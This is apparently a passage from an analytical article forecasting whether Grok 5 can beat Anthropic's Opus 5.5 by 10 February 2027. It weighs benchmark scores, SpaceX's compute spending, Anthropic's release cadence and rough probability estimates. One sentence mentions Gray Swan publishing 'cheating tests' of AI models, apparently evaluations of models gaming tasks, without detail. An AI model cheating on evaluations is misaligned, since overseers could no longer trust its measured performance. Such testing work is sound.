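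Legal work is an even clearer example. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Opus 4.8 advertises its uncertainty*, the legal AI company Harvey called Opus 4.8 the first model to pass 10% of the tasks on its benchmark. Opus 4.8 was still the newest Opus in early July. In September, SpaceX's AI division reported 19.6% for Grok 4.7 on the same benchmark, nearly double the 10% mark.

Grok needs about 17 more points on version 5 of the index to match Opus 5.5. The two remaining releases, Grok 4.8 and Grok 5, would have to gain an average of 8.5 points each, slightly less than the estimated gain of Grok 4.7. If Grok 4.9 comes out in between, the average falls to under six. Grok 5 should also benefit from a much larger base model, whereas Grok 4.8 is only slightly larger than its predecessor.

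This calculation could be wrong for several reasons. Grok 4.7's score is an estimate, and probably too high. Musk said in November that Grok 4.8 did not impress him yet, so it may gain less than 8.5 points and leave more for Grok 5 to make up. Extra parameters can also help less than expected, as Grok 4.7's results on factual questions showed.

SpaceX has plenty of money and computing capacity to put into the attempt. In October it was confident it would install 10 gigawatts of new computing capacity in 2027, almost 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. SpaceX also expected capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, more than twice its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion. The spending covers the whole company, not only AI.

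The new capacity is less relevant to the forecast than it sounds, because SpaceX can install only a small part of the 10 gigawatts before 10 February, and a model due by then must already be mostly trained. Anthropic is also using some of SpaceX's existing capacity. The extra chips matter more for later versions of Grok 5 and for serving a very large model to many customers.

The software rewrite could help sooner. Musk described it in December as complete, so Grok 5 can use systems the developers have already debugged on Grok 4.8. If the new software is much faster, Grok 5 can do more reinforcement learning in the same time, but SpaceX has published no measurements of its speed. Software that worked for a 2.5-trillion-parameter model may also need changes for one that is two to four times as large and has to be spread over more chips.

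There is perhaps a 65% chance that a finished Grok 5 would beat Opus 5.5 in general ability. Combined with a one-in-five chance of a release by 10 February, that gives the forecast as Musk made it about a 13% chance of coming true. Both estimates are rough, but the result would stay low even with more generous ones. A 40% chance of release by that date and an 80% chance of a win would still give only 32%.

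To check the result, readers will need scores for both models from the same version of the index, with their effort settings.

Grok 5's result will interest other developers too, because few models this large have been built and publicly tested. 新智元 expects a large lead in mathematics, programming or science to encourage them to keep enlarging their base models, and a disappointing result to make them put more resources into architecture, data and reasoning. It also warns that one model is not enough to decide between these approaches, because poor training data or a fault in the new software could explain a weak result, and reinforcement learning could explain a strong one.

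### Can Grok 5 lead the field?

To lead the field, Grok 5 would have to beat the models its competitors offer when it is released. Fable 5.2 had already taken first place on the Intelligence Index when Musk made his forecast. By 1 December, when Gray Swan published its cheating tests, OpenAI had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had added Gemini 4 Neon. Even the two companies' older models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, had ranked above Grok 4.7.

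Anthropic will probably have released a newer Opus by then, too. It released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, followed by 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and, on 22 September 2026, 5.5. That is five new versions in about ten months, or one every 60 days on average, which was also the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. At that pace, the next two versions would arrive around 21 November 2026 and 20 January 2027.

On 6 December the first of these was about two weeks late. It may have been close, because 新智元 reported that work suspected to come from a test version of Opus 5.6 was circulating online, although Anthropic had confirmed nothing. Opus 5.5 would still be the newest Opus on 10 February only if Anthropic went 141 days without releasing a new one, more than twice its average gap.

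A new Opus would considerably raise the score Grok needs. Opus 5 gained five points on its predecessor and Opus 5.5 gained 14. If the next Opus gains five, it would score 63 on version 5 of the index, and Grok would need to gain 22 points in two releases to come close. If it gains 14, it would score 72, and Grok would need to gain 31. Grok improved rapidly in the summer, when Grok 4.7 probably gained ten points, but Opus 5.5 gained more, so the gap grew from 13 points to about 17.

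Anthropic may also have a better model than its newest public one. When it released Opus 4.8, a small number of organisations were already using a stronger class of model, Mythos, for cybersecurity work. *Claude Opus 4.8 advertises its uncertainty* reports that Anthropic planned to offer Mythos more widely once it had built safeguards. A company with a stronger model in reserve can respond to a strong Grok within weeks. SpaceX may have better models in training too, but the 10-trillion-parameter one might be Grok 5 itself.

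Grok 5 therefore probably has less than a 5% chance of coming out by 10 February and ranking first overall. It has a much better chance of leading in a few kinds of work, such as circuit design and legal tasks, where Grok 4.7 is already strong. SpaceX's engineering records could extend its lead in design. Musk named no test in his forecast, so he could point to results like these and say Grok 5 had passed Opus 5.5, even if it was still behind on the index.
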